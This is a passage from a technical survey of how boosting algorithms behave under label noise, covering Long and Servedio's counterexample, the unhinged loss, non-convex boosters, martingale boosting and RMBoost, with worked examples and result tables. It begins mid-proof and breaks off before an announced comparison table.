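The general proof works with the slope of an example's expected loss,

D(v) = (1-η)φ′(v) - ηφ′(-v).

This slope is negative at v = 0, since η is below ½, and it never decreases as v grows. It becomes positive for large v because φ′(v) tends to zero. A higher score then barely reduces the loss on a correct label, while the loss on a wrong label keeps rising at least as steeply as it did at zero.

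At the minimum, the slopes with respect to both votes are zero:

D(a) + 2γD(γ(a-b)) + γD(γ(a+5b)) = 0,

5D(γ(a+5b)) = 2D(γ(a-b)).

Long and Servedio look for a solution with b = (1+γ)a, which puts the penalizers just on the wrong side of zero. For each γ, the second equation fixes the product aγ at some value, say c. Substituting it into the first equation leaves

D(c/γ) = -6γD((6+5γ)c).

As γ approaches zero, the left side is the slope at a very large score, which is positive, and the right side approaches zero. As γ grows, the left side falls below zero while the right side stays positive. Both sides are continuous, so they must be equal at some γ, which the proof shows is below 1/6. For the exponential loss with 10% noise, this γ is about 0.07, and the votes are 1.32 and 1.41.

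### Stopping early and limiting the votes

With γ = 0.01, early stopping would work. The initial slope is much steeper for x₁ than for x₂, so the first round sets a to 1.14 and the classifier labels all four examples correctly. The second round sets b to about 10.4, and the classifier then mislabels the penalizers.

Long and Servedio rule out this escape by rotating the data around the origin. The loss depends only on the inner products of the votes with the examples, so its minimum rotates with the data. They choose the angle so that the minimum lies on one of the axes, where a single base classifier can reach it. With the γ from their proof, the loss also falls more steeply along this axis than along the other. The booster therefore picks the corresponding base classifier first, reaches the minimum in one step and stays there. The resulting classifier is wrong on half the examples, however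 many rounds the booster runs.

Limiting the votes fails for a different reason, and the proof uses different data. One positive example lies at (2γ, -γ) and another at (-γ, 2γ), with slightly more weight on the first. Equal votes would classify both correctly. But if the votes can add up to at most C and γ is tiny, all the scores are close to zero, where any convex potential is nearly a straight line. Raising a positive score then reduces the loss about as much as raising a negative one by the same amount. If the weights are 1.1 and 1, a unit of a reduces the loss in proportion to 2 × 1.1 - 1 = 1.2, and a unit of b in proportion to 2 - 1.1 = 0.9. The booster therefore gives all of C to a and misclassifies the example at (-γ, 2γ).

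This failure depends little on noise. Noise multiplies both rates by 1 - 2η, so for small enough γ the same limit causes the same mistake on clean data. The proof also requires C to be fixed before the booster sees the data. Long and Servedio suspect that adapting C to the data would not make the booster noise-tolerant, but they did not prove it.

### Twenty-one binary features

The theorem uses base classifiers that return real numbers, whereas a stump on a yes-or-no feature returns only two values. To test whether this matters, Long and Servedio built a similar problem with 21 features, each equal to +1 or -1. They generated 100 data sets, each with 4,000 examples, of which half were positive on average. The table shows how many features agree with an example's true label.

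| Group | Examples | Features 1–11 | Features 12–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1,000 | 11 | 10 |
| Pullers | 1,000 | 11 | 0 |
| Penalizers | 2,000 | 5 | 6 |

At least 11 of the 21 features agree with the label in every example, so a simple majority vote gets all the examples right. A vote over the first 11 features alone is unanimously correct on the large-margin examples and the pullers but gets every penalizer wrong, by six votes to five.

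Long and Servedio flipped each label with a probability of 10%, then ran three boosters for 100 rounds each. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. They do not say whether they counted errors against the true labels or the noisy ones. The boosters did badly either way, because the majority vote would have an error of 0% on the true labels and about 10% on the noisy ones.

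For the distribution behind these data sets, the exact minimiser of the exponential loss gives each of the first 11 features a weight of about 0.089 and each of the other ten about 0.027. The large-margin examples then score 1.25 times their true label, the pullers 0.70 times and the penalizers -0.034 times, so the penalizers, which are half of all the examples, are misclassified. AdaBoost's error probably stayed below 50% because weights fitted to a finite sample vary from feature to feature, which causes some penalizers to be classified correctly.

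### Richer sums of base classifiers

The failure depends on what the sum of base classifiers can represent. If a share p of the examples at some input are positive, random label noise changes the share to η + (1-2η)p. This is above ½ exactly when p is, so the best prediction at each input stays the same. An ensemble that could set the score of every input separately would make the best prediction everywhere.

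In the four-example problem, such an ensemble would give every example a score of 1.10, for a total loss of 2.40. The lowest loss a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can reach is 3.46. A weighted sum makes either a few errors with high loss on the large-margin example or many errors with low loss on the penalizers, whereas freely chosen scores make the loss equally low for every error.

Long and Servedio use this point to reconcile their theorem with proofs that boosting is consistent, meaning that its error approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. Peter Bartlett and Mikhail Traskin proved this for AdaBoost if it stops after a suitable number of rounds. They assume that sums of base classifiers can bring the loss as close as desired to the lowest value that any function achieves. The two features in the four-example problem do not meet this condition.

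Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a general version. If the learner may choose any function, minimising any convex potential gives a classifier that is equally accurate with and without random noise, but rich classes of functions need more training data. They also point out that the four-example problem becomes trivial if the sum includes a constant, since all the labels are positive. A constant would not solve the problem with 21 features, where the classes are balanced.

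### The unhinged loss

Van Rooyen and colleagues wanted a convex loss that would work with plain weighted sums. They proposed the unhinged loss, 1 - v, which is the hinge loss without the floor at zero. It is not a convex potential because it becomes negative for margins above 1 and keeps falling.

With noise, the expected loss of an example with score v is

(1-η)(1-v) + η(1+v) = 1 - (1-2η)v.

Noise therefore makes the loss's slope shallower but does not change the ranking of classifiers. The slope never turns positive, however large the score, so the proof for convex potentials does not apply. The length of the vector of vote weights must be limited, since otherwise the loss could decrease without bound.

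With a limit on the L2 length, the best votes are proportional to the average of each example's features times its label. For the four examples with γ = 0.01, this average is (0.2575, 0.0075). The vote for x₁ is much larger than the vote for x₂, so all four examples are classified correctly. Random label noise at any rate below ½ shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction, so the classifications stay the same.

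Van Rooyen and colleagues also tested the loss on samples of 800 examples drawn from Long and Servedio's three points, with γ = ½. They compared it with the hinge loss and the non-convex t-logistic loss. The table gives the average test error over 125 trials.

| Noise rate | Hinge | t-logistic | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 38% | 22% | 0% |
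| 40% | 42% | 22% | 0% |
| 49% | 47% | 39% | 34% |

They prove that the unhinged loss is, up to shifting and rescaling, the only convex loss that ranks all classifiers in the same order with and without random noise. That property requires φ(v) + φ(-v) to be constant, and a convex function can satisfy this only if it is a straight line. In practice, a strong L2 penalty keeps all the scores near zero, where a smooth convex potential is almost straight, so the votes point in nearly the same direction as those of the unhinged loss.

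But a learner can be unaffected by noise and still be inaccurate. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, give an example with three positive points:

- (1, 0), with a quarter of the weight
- (γ, √(1-γ²)), with a quarter of the weight
- (γ, -2γ), with half of the weight

The sign of x₁ again classifies every point correctly. But for γ = 0.01, the unhinged loss gives votes proportional to (0.2575, 0.24). The heaviest point then scores -0.002, so the classifier is wrong half of the time even without noise. AdaBoost would classify these clean data correctly.

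The unhinged loss's linearity also causes this failure. The same improvement in an example's score lowers the loss equally whether the example is already classified correctly or not. In boosting, the loss's slope does not depend on the current votes, so every round can select the same base classifier and the ensemble never improves on it. Long and Servedio acknowledge that other researchers have obtained reasonable accuracy with the unhinged loss on natural data. Their counterexample shows only that noise tolerance in van Rooyen and colleagues' sense guarantees nothing about accuracy.

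### The loss or the model class

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, blame the failure on the class of weighted sums and write that "Losses or algorithms are neither to blame". An earlier version, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), begins with why the failure seems paradoxical. The logistic loss and several others come from proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. With 10% noise, the true probability of a positive label is 90% at all four examples, so a proper loss should lead to the right answer.

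It does so only if the model can express that answer. Mansour and colleagues show this with a booster called ModaBoost. In each round, ModaBoost selects a region of the input space and a base classifier, and adds the classifier's vote only to inputs in that region. If the region is always the whole space, the result is an ordinary weighted sum. If the region is a leaf of the current tree, ModaBoost grows a decision tree.

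On the four examples with the square loss, the weighted sum falls to 50% accuracy within two rounds, while the tree reaches the best possible prediction in one. In small experiments with four losses, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers always reached that prediction, but weighted sums failed whenever γ was below some threshold. One of the losses treated the two classes differently, and Mansour and colleagues prove that such losses do not prevent weighted sums from failing. With a suitable puller, weighted sums can even get three of the four examples wrong.

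The tree's success on these data is weak evidence for trees, since a tree without splits already gives the right answer, as would a weighted sum with a constant term. The more useful result is that, for a loss that treats the classes alike, the leaves of larger trees keep the sign of their predictions despite the noise, because it changes a leaf's share of positive examples from p to η + (1-2η)p. This assumes that exactly a share η of the labels in each leaf are wrong, which is realistic only for leaves with many examples. Mansour and colleagues explicitly set aside how well the tree predicts new inputs.

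The theorem is not in dispute. It applies to boosters that combine a convex potential with weighted sums of fixed base classifiers, and changing either part can avoid the failure. BrownBoost, for example, uses a non-convex potential, while boosters that build branching programs combine the same base classifiers differently. Mansour and colleagues are right that many later papers left out the condition on the model. They excerpted dozens of citing papers and found only one, by Schapire, that mentioned the need for sufficiently rich base classifiers. But the failure does not come from the model alone, as the earlier version of their paper acknowledges, because the unhinged loss solves the four-example problem with the same weighted sums.

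### From stumps to deep trees

The 21-feature problem can show how deep the trees in a boosted ensemble must be to avoid the failure. A sum of stumps is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so its exact minimiser misclassifies the penalizers.

Trees with two levels of splits do no better, although they add products of two features to the score. Flipping the sign of every feature and every label leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the best score must change sign when all the features do. A product of two features keeps its sign, so it cannot contribute. The exact minimiser is therefore the same weighted sum as before, and it still misclassifies the penalizers.

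Three levels are enough. Let s be the sum of features 1 to 11 and t the sum of features 12 to 21. The score

0.1s + 0.005t(121 - s²)

equals 1.1 times the true label in all three groups, which is almost exactly the ideal value for the exponential loss at 10% noise. For a positive penalizer, s = -1 and t = 2, so the score is -0.1 + 1.2. Multiplying out the formula gives products of at most three features, and a sum of trees with eight leaves each can represent these.

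A booster might not find this score from 4,000 examples. The penalizers can take 194,040 different forms, so almost all of the 2,000 in a sample are unique. A deep tree can isolate many of them and fit their labels, including the wrong ones. If all the examples in a leaf have the same true label and 10% of labels are wrong, a leaf with one example has a 10% chance of getting the wrong sign, while a leaf with five has a 0.9% chance.

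The theorem therefore does not explain why AdaBoost did badly in Dietterich's experiments, where the base classifiers were full C4.5 trees. Those ensembles could represent far more than a weighted sum of features, but had trouble learning from a limited number of noisy examples. More data can help deep trees by putting more examples in each leaf, but it would make boosted stumps on the 21 features worse, because a larger sample brings the votes closer to the exact minimiser and the error on the true labels closer to 50%.

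## Boosting algorithms that limit or abandon hard examples

An example that AdaBoost keeps misclassifying gains weight without limit, whether it is hard or mislabelled. Some algorithms designed to tolerate noise cap this weight, others lower it once the example seems unlikely to be classified correctly, and others sort examples by the predictions they receive, regardless of their labels. Most proofs of noise tolerance are for the sorting approach, which also needs the most data.

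### Capping the weight

A booster that minimises a potential gives each example a weight equal to the steepness of the potential at that example's margin. The table shows these weights before the booster rescales them to add up to 1.

| Margin | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | MadaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| -6 | 403 | 0.998 | 1 |
| -3 | 20 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, says that LogitBoost and similar boosters tolerate noise better than AdaBoost because their example weights are bounded. But under a convex potential, an example's weight never falls as the ensemble misclassifies it by a larger margin, so Long and Servedio's four-example proof also applies to MadaBoost.

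Rocco Servedio's smooth boosting (2003) limits how much of the total weight any one example can hold. According to Long and Servedio, smooth boosters can tolerate even malicious noise, at rates that depend on the base classifiers' edge γ. The edge is the amount by which their weighted accuracy exceeds one half.

A rough calculation with MadaBoost's weights shows why the edge matters. Suppose boosting continues only while at least 10% of the 1,000 training examples are misclassified. Each misclassified example has the maximum weight of 1, so the total weight is at least 100 and no example accounts for more than 1% of it. An adversary who controls five examples therefore controls at most 5% of the total weight.

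Suppose an adversary's examples hold a share q of the total weight, and a useful base classifier with edge γ is right on ½ + γ of the remaining weight. If it gets all the adversary's examples wrong, its measured accuracy is (1-q)(½+γ). A worthless classifier that guesses on the genuine examples but matches the adversary's labels has a measured accuracy of (1-q)/2 + q. The useful classifier has the higher accuracy only if q is below γ/(1+γ), which is about 9% for an edge of 0.1 and 1% for an edge of 0.01. If each example's weight is capped at ten times the uniform weight, this limits the adversary to about 0.9% of the examples for an edge of 0.1 and 0.1% for an edge of 0.01.

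This dependence on the edge is compatible with Long and Servedio's theorem. Their proof fixes the noise rate first and then chooses data on which the edge is small enough for the booster to fail. The theorem therefore rules out a single noise rate that is tolerable for every edge, but it does not rule out a tolerable rate that shrinks with the edge.

The soft margins of Gunnar Rätsch, Takashi Onoda and Klaus-Robert Müller (2001) also limit the influence of hard examples. In one version, the learner chooses non-negative votes that add up to 1 and maximises

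ρ - C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ),

where each example's normalised margin must be at least ρ - ξᵢ and no ξᵢ may be negative. An example can miss the common target ρ by ξᵢ, at a price of C per unit. By linear programming duality, this price is also a cap on weights: the example weights that correspond to the solution add up to 1, and none exceeds C. With C = 0.01, the learner must spread its attention over at least 100 examples.

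Long and Servedio cite soft margins as a form of L1-regularised boosting. Their proof does not directly cover the penalty above, which has a corner like the hinge loss. However, the hinge loss did badly in van Rooyen and colleagues' noisy trials. The user also has to choose C, usually by validation on labels that may be wrong.

### Giving up on an example

Yoav Freund's Boost-by-Majority (1995) fixes the number of rounds in advance and gives every base classifier one vote. It assumes that each has an edge of at least γ. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, define its potential by working backwards. After the last round, the potential is 1 for a negative margin and 0 otherwise. At every earlier round t,

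Φₜ(m) = (½+γ) Φₜ₊₁(m+1) + (½-γ) Φₜ₊₁(m-1).

The potential is the probability that an example with margin m ends up misclassified if each remaining vote is right with probability ½ + γ. The example's weight is how much the next vote changes this probability, Φₜ₊₁(m-1) - Φₜ₊₁(m+1). For 21 rounds and an edge of 0.1, the weights before rescaling are as follows.

| Margin | 15 rounds left | 5 rounds left |
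|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| -2 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| -4 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| -6 | 0.15 | 0 |

With 15 rounds left, an example that all six classifiers so far have misclassified has about the same weight as one that three of them classified correctly. With five rounds left, an example with six more wrong votes than correct ones has zero weight, because even five correct votes would leave it misclassified. The potential flattens at both ends, so it is not convex.

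BrownBoost, which Freund published in 2001, is the limit of this scheme as the number of rounds goes to infinity. It replaces the countdown of rounds with a clock t and gives more accurate base classifiers larger votes. In Cheamanunkul and colleagues' version, the clock runs from 0 to 1 and the potential is

Φ(m,t) = ½ [1 - erf((m + b(1-t)) / √(2(1-t)))],

where erf is the error function from statistics and b is a constant. The weight is proportional to exp(-(m + b(1-t))²/(2(1-t))), a bell curve centred on the margin -b(1-t). As time runs out, the curve narrows and its centre moves towards zero, so the booster concentrates on examples that are still close to the boundary.

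After fitting each base classifier, BrownBoost solves two equations for the classifier's vote and the time step. One requires the classifier to do no better than chance on the new weights, as in AdaBoost. The other keeps the total potential constant, which fixes the final training error before the first round. All margins start at zero, where the potential is ½[1 - erf(b/√2)], and at t = 1 the average potential equals the share of misclassified examples, so a target error of 10% gives b = 1.28. As the target error approaches zero, BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost.

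The user has to choose this target without knowing how many labels are wrong. If the target is too low, the clock slows down and may never reach 1. Cheamanunkul and colleagues tested different targets on the 21-feature problem, measuring training error against the true labels. With 10% of labels flipped, BrownBoost's error was 40% with a target of 8% and 14% with a target of 12%. With 20% flipped, raising the target from 18% to 22% reduced the error from 34% to zero.

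They therefore start with a target of zero and raise it slightly whenever the clock stalls. The table shows the resulting test errors on the same problem, again measured against the true labels and averaged over ten runs with 1,600 training examples and 200 rounds. RobustBoost, Freund's 2009 successor to BrownBoost, can also aim for a minimum normalised margin.

| Labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
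|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

At 30% noise, AdaBoost and LogitBoost stopped improving after about 50 rounds, while mislabelled large-margin examples continued to influence the votes. BrownBoost and RobustBoost had largely stopped giving weight to those examples by round 100 and went on to correct their errors on the penalizer examples.

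Long and Servedio designed this problem to make boosters that use convex potentials fail, so it favors the alternatives. Freund also tested RobustBoost on a problem from Mease and Wyner with 20 features, in which the label depends on whether the first five add up to at least 2.5. With stumps, 2,000 training examples and 10% noise, the error against the true labels was 11.5% for AdaBoost, 7.1% for LogitBoost and 4.3% for RobustBoost. At 20% noise, the errors were 15.6%, 11.2% and 6.5%. When he scored the boosters on noisy test labels, all three did worse with two-level trees than with stumps.

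Giving up on hard examples can reduce accuracy when their labels are right, because some of them are informative. Cheamanunkul and colleagues measured this on Satimage, a satellite image dataset, using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

| Satimage, 4,504 training examples | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
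|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.976 |
| 20% flipped | 0.968 | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.972 |

The non-convex boosters score about 0.006 lower on the original labels and higher by a similar amount or less on the noisy ones. Cheamanunkul and colleagues write that both significantly beat LogitBoost in every setting, but their figures for the original labels contradict this. With a quarter of the training data, BrownBoost matched AdaBoost on the original labels and scored 0.015 higher on the noisy ones. On a set of face images, all four boosters scored above 0.997 with or without noise.

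### Sorting examples into bins

A branching program is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. In boosting, each internal node holds a base classifier, and an input follows the classifiers' predictions until it reaches a final bin. Kalai and Servedio (2005), in *Boosting in the presence of noise*, adapted an algorithm by Yishay Mansour and David McAllester that builds such a program in these steps:

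1. Put all the training examples in one bin.
2. In each bin, balance the positive and negative examples and fit a base classifier to the balanced set.
3. Split the bin whose classifier most reduces the total uncertainty. A bin's uncertainty is 2√(p(1-p)), where p is its share of positive examples, multiplied by the share of all examples in the bin.
4. Merge bins as long as all the merges together undo less than half of the reduction from the split.
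5. Repeat from step 2 until the error is low enough. Each bin then predicts its majority class.

Without merging, the tree could become exponentially large, and each bin would hold too few examples.

An example's route depends on what the classifiers predict from its features, not on its label. If the same input appears once with the right label and once with the wrong one, both copies go to the same bin, whereas AdaBoost would give the mislabeled copy more weight each time a classifier predicted the right label. Random label noise at rate η therefore stays at rate η within every bin, and if η is known, the booster can calculate a bin's true share of positive examples from the noisy share.

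Step 2 does use the labels, and label noise makes a bin harder to balance. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 examples in a bin are truly positive and 10% of the labels are wrong. Kalai and Servedio's filter randomly discards two thirds of the examples labelled negative. This leaves equal numbers of truly positive and truly negative examples, but more of the truly negative ones have wrong labels. The filter then changes about 18% of the remaining positive labels to negative, which makes the noise rate equal in the two classes.

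| | Truly positive: labelled + | Truly positive: labelled - | Truly negative: labelled + | Truly negative: labelled - |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bin | 270 | 30 | 70 | 630 |
| After discarding | 270 | 10 | 70 | 210 |
| After relabelling | 222 | 58 | 58 | 222 |

The base learner gets a balanced set with ordinary random noise, which it must tolerate. In this bin, the filter discards 44% of the data and raises the noise rate from 10% to about 21%. As the minority's true share falls towards η, the noise rate after filtering approaches 50%. Kalai and Servedio therefore stop splitting a bin and accept its majority prediction when the minority's true share drops below η + τ/2, where τ is a small value that the user chooses. They prove that the final error against the true labels is at most η + τ.

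Long and Servedio point out that this kind of guarantee is enough for their counterexample, because it has only four equally weighted examples and any classifier with an error below 25% gets all of them right.

### A fixed grid of bins

*Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008; the full version of a 2005 conference paper) replaces the splits and merges with a fixed grid. The first base classifier sends an example to the right if it predicts the positive class and to the left otherwise. After two predictions there are three bins, for examples with zero, one or two positive predictions. Each bin has its own classifier, which the booster trains on the examples there after applying Kalai and Servedio's filter. After T stages, the booster predicts the majority vote of the classifiers along the example's path.

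The booster also randomises some of a classifier's outputs so that it predicts each class equally often on the balanced examples. This halves the guaranteed edge but makes the classifier beat chance on both classes. At each stage, a truly positive example then moves right with probability at least ½ + γ/2, and a truly negative one moves left with at least the same probability. Each example follows a biased random walk, and its chance of ending on the wrong side is at most exp(-γ²T/8). As in Kalai and Servedio's algorithm, some bins become too lopsided to split and are labelled with their majority class, so the overall error can again be as high as η + τ.

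Boost-by-Majority can be represented on the same grid, but it trains only one classifier per stage and weights examples by how many earlier predictions matched their labels. Long and Servedio tried to prove the same noise tolerance for it but failed. The evidence that BrownBoost and RobustBoost work well is therefore experimental, and Freund himself called for more experiments.

The guarantee for martingale boosting relies on a very large program. The proof uses T = 8 ln(3/τ)/γ² stages and up to T(T+1)/2 base classifiers. For γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, this is 3,276 stages and about 5.4 million classifiers, although each input passes through at most 3,276 of them. The algorithm also treats a bin as negligible only if fewer than about three inputs in a billion reach it. These are worst-case figures, but even a smaller program divides the data among bins, which leaves less data to train each classifier.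 Long and Servedio recommend such boosters mainly where training data is plentiful.

The original algorithm also gains little from a base classifier whose edge is much larger than the guaranteed one. The later *Adaptive Martingale Boosting* changes the random walks to take advantage of such classifiers.

Both kinds of branching program need the noise rate. If it is unknown, one can run the booster with a range of values and keep the best result. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that learning algorithms often need an upper bound on the noise rate and explains how to estimate one from separate data when the noise is random.

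### Why the guarantee stops at the noise rate

A black-box booster can run the base learner on any examples but cannot inspect how the learner works. Kalai and Servedio prove that no efficient black-box booster can guarantee accuracy above 1 - η against the true labels, where η is the label noise rate.

Suppose that 5% of inputs are truly positive and that 10% of labels are wrong. Of 1,000 examples, 45 are positive and correctly labelled, while 95 are negative but labelled positive. Only 32% of the examples labelled positive are truly positive, so selecting by label cannot produce a balanced set. On an unbalanced set, a base learner can always predict "negative" and still beat chance, which gives the booster no information about where the positive examples are.

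The proof constructs a base learner that helps the booster as little as the rules allow. The learner has the correct function built in but returns it only if its sample contains many distinct examples, nearly half of them truly positive. Otherwise it memorises the majority label of any example it has seen many times and labels everything else negative. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the correct function from a random one, so the booster cannot learn it without help. This step assumes, as cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. A booster with unlimited time could try every possible guess about which labels are wrong.

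The theorem limits what a booster can guarantee for every base learner, so it is consistent with BrownBoost's 0% error at 10% noise. The limit also no longer applies if the covariance between the base learner's predictions and the true labels is always bounded away from zero. This stronger assumption rules out constant predictions, and under it Kalai and Servedio's algorithm can reach any accuracy below 100%.

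### Noise that varies between inputs

The filter for balancing a bin works only if all the examples in the bin have the same noise rate. Massart noise breaks this condition because its rate can vary between inputs, up to a limit η. Diakonikolas, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2021) therefore returned to smooth boosting in *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*. They used the same weights as MadaBoost, which are 1 when the margin m is negative and exp(-m) when it is positive.

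Capping the weights is not enough here. If a truly positive input is mislabelled 10% of the time and its current score is 3, its correctly labelled copies have a total weight of 0.9 × exp(-3), or 0.045, while its mislabelled copies, with each weight capped at 1, have a total weight of 0.1. The wrong label then has 69% of the weight at this input, so the weights do not steer a base learner toward the correct one.

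The algorithm avoids this by withholding every example whose score is too large in either direction, whatever its label. If the base learner tolerates noise rates up to ½ - α, the cutoff is

s = ln((1-η)/(η+c)), with c = 4ηα/(1-2α).

For η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the cutoff is 2.0, where the wrong label holds 45% of the weight. The algorithm also checks its error on the withheld examples. If the error is too high, it subtracts the sign of the current score from the score at every input, which makes all the predictions less confident and brings the withheld examples back into training. The algorithm stops when little weight remains outside the withheld set.

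Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the final classifier disagrees with at most a fraction η(1 + O(α)) of the observed labels. This bound can be far above the best possible error. If the labels of 1% of inputs are wrong 30% of the time and all the others are right, a perfect classifier disagrees with only 0.3% of the labels, but the algorithm's bound is about 30%. Under the same cryptographic assumption as before, they also prove that no efficient black-box booster can guarantee an error substantially below η, even when very few inputs have noisy labels.

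"Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise" applies its boosting algorithm to give the first efficient method for learning unions of axis-aligned rectangles under Massart noise. A decision tree's positive region is such a union, with one rectangle per positive leaf. For k rectangles and d features, the number of examples needed grows as d to a power proportional to k, so the guarantee is practical only for very small trees or few features.

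## Robust minimax boosting and noisy labels

Boosting algorithms usually minimize a potential function, and the choice of function determines how they treat wrong labels. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, present RMBoost, an algorithm that doesn't use a potential function. It looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over a set of distributions that resemble the training data.

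### The worst case over a set of distributions

For each base classifier h, RMBoost averages yh(x) over the n training examples. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution of inputs and labels under which the expected value of yh(x) is within λ of that average for every h, with λ = 1/√n by default. If a stump agrees with 80% of 1,000 labels, its average is 0.6 and λ is 0.032, so the set contains only distributions under which the stump agrees with 78.4% to 81.6% of the labels.

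RMBoost then minimises, over all classifiers, the largest error probability that any distribution in the set can produce. The classifiers may randomise their answers. Mazuelas and Álvarez prove that a weighted sum F of the base classifiers solves this problem. It predicts +1 with probability ½ + F(x), and its votes μ₁, …, μ_T minimise

½ - (1/n) Σ yᵢF(xᵢ) + λ(|μ₁| + … + |μ_T|),

subject to -½ ≤ F(x) ≤ ½ at every input. The first two terms are the randomised classifier's error on the training set, since it is wrong on an example with probability ½ - yF(x). The last term comes from the worst case: a distribution in the set can lower each average by λ, which costs λ per unit of vote. The lowest value of the whole expression is the minimax risk. In practice one predicts the sign of F, whose error is at most twice that of the randomised classifier and often no higher.

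Apart from the penalty, this is the unhinged loss of van Rooyen and colleagues, shifted, with a limit on every score. Once an example's score reaches the limit, the booster can lower the sum of the errors only by improving the scores of other examples. A wrong label can add at most 1 to that sum, the same maximum as any other mistake.

The default λ allows for sampling error but very little label noise. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers the stump's average from 0.6 to 0.48, so the true distribution lies far outside the uncertainty set. The minimax risk is then no longer an upper bound on the true error, and the guarantees need a separate term for noise.

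### Adding base classifiers

There are far too many possible trees to include all their votes in one optimisation. RMBoost therefore uses column generation, a standard technique for large linear programs:

1. Give every example a weight of 1/n and its training label.
2. Fit a base classifier h to the weighted examples. Stop if the weighted sum of label times h(x) is λ or less, because another vote would then cost at least as much as it gains.
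3. Add h to the ensemble and recompute all the votes by solving the linear program, with the score limits imposed only at the training examples.
4. Use the solution of the dual program to set new weights and labels, drop base classifiers that no longer pay for their votes, and return to step 2.

The dual program has a variable for each score limit, and this variable is zero unless the score has reached the limit. An example whose score lies strictly between -½ and ½ therefore keeps a weight of 1/n, however many rounds have misclassified it. For a correctly classified example at the limit, the dual variable reduces the weight and can even reverse the label, so the next base classifier is trained not to raise that score further. A mislabelled example whose score has reached the limit opposite its given label can still gain weight.

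Mazuelas and Álvarez acknowledge that RMBoost scales poorly to large training sets compared with AdaBoost, because the program it solves in each round has two constraints for every training example.

### What the guarantees cover

The theory allows each label to flip with a probability that depends on the input and on the true class. This covers random classification noise, Massart noise and an adversary who always flips the labels of chosen examples. It does not cover made-up inputs, because the distribution of inputs must stay the same.

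Let η be the overall share of wrong labels. The main theorem compares the randomised classifier's error R with R₀, the error of an ideal RMBoost that has unlimited clean data:

R ≤ R₀ + ε_opt + (ε_est + 2η + λ)D.

Here ε_opt measures how far the algorithm stopped from the exact solution, ε_est bounds the sampling error in the averages, and D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classifiers' votes. The 2η appears because flipping one label changes yh(x) by at most 2. With 10% of labels wrong, noise can add as much as 0.2 per unit of D, and more data does not remove this term.

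A second bound is tighter when every example has nearly the same chance of a wrong label. It replaces 2η with 2s, where s is the standard deviation of that chance across examples, and divides everything after R₀ by 1 - 2η. If half of the examples have a 5% chance of a wrong label and the other half 15%, noise adds at most 0.125 per unit of D. If the chance is 10% everywhere, s is zero and only the sampling and optimisation terms remain. If an adversary flips a chosen tenth of the labels, s is 0.3 and the first bound is tighter.

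The bound for the Bayes risk, the lowest error any classifier can reach, has the same form as the first bound, plus a term ε_approx for how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the Bayes rule. The factor D is also larger because it includes the total size of the votes in that sum.

These guarantees hold for finite samples, but they are informative only when the samples are large. Mazuelas and Álvarez bound ε_est using the complexity of the base classifiers. For stumps on the Diabetes data in their experiments, with 8 features and about 690 training examples, the bound is roughly 0.8, too large to be informative about an error rate. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400,000 examples.

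### The four examples again

Like the unhinged loss, RMBoost can produce a classifier that is unaffected by noise but still wrong, as Long and Servedio's four examples show. With γ = 0.01, the label times x₂ averages only 0.0075. Once the training set has more than about 18,000 clean examples, λ drops below this value, and increasing the vote for either x₁ or x₂ improves the objective despite the penalty. RMBoost raises the vote for x₁ to 0.5, where the large-margin example's score reaches its limit, and the vote for x₂ to 9.9, where the puller's score does. Each penalizer then scores -0.094, so F has the wrong sign on half of the examples.

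Flipping 10% of the labels leads to the same votes, except that x₂ enters only with about 28,000 examples or more. With fewer examples, the penalty keeps x₂ out and all four predictions are right. When x₂ enters, the randomised classifier's error falls from 37% to 30%, but the error of its sign rises from zero to 50%.

This is consistent with the theorems. The first guarantee, a comparison with the ideal RMBoost, holds because the ideal RMBoost makes the same mistakes. The second, a bound against the Bayes risk, is uninformative here because ε_approx is about 0.98. It is useful only if the base classifiers are rich enough. According to Mazuelas and Álvarez, trees with d + 1 leaves suffice for d features.

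### RMBoost against eight other boosters

The main experiments used eight data sets with 540 to 1,055 examples each, including data on credit decisions, diabetes diagnoses and survival on the Titanic. Mazuelas and Álvarez averaged results over 100 random splits and used each method's default settings. For uniform noise, they flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random. For adversarial noise, they trained LogitBoost on clean labels and flipped the labels of the examples with the largest margins.

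Four of the competitors are designed for noisy labels: BrownBoost and RobustBoost, which stop trying to fit examples they are unlikely to classify correctly; XGBoost with a quadratic loss; and Robust-GBDT, which uses a non-convex loss. In the table, a rank of 1 would mean the lowest error on every clean data set. The other columns show the rise in error, in percentage points.

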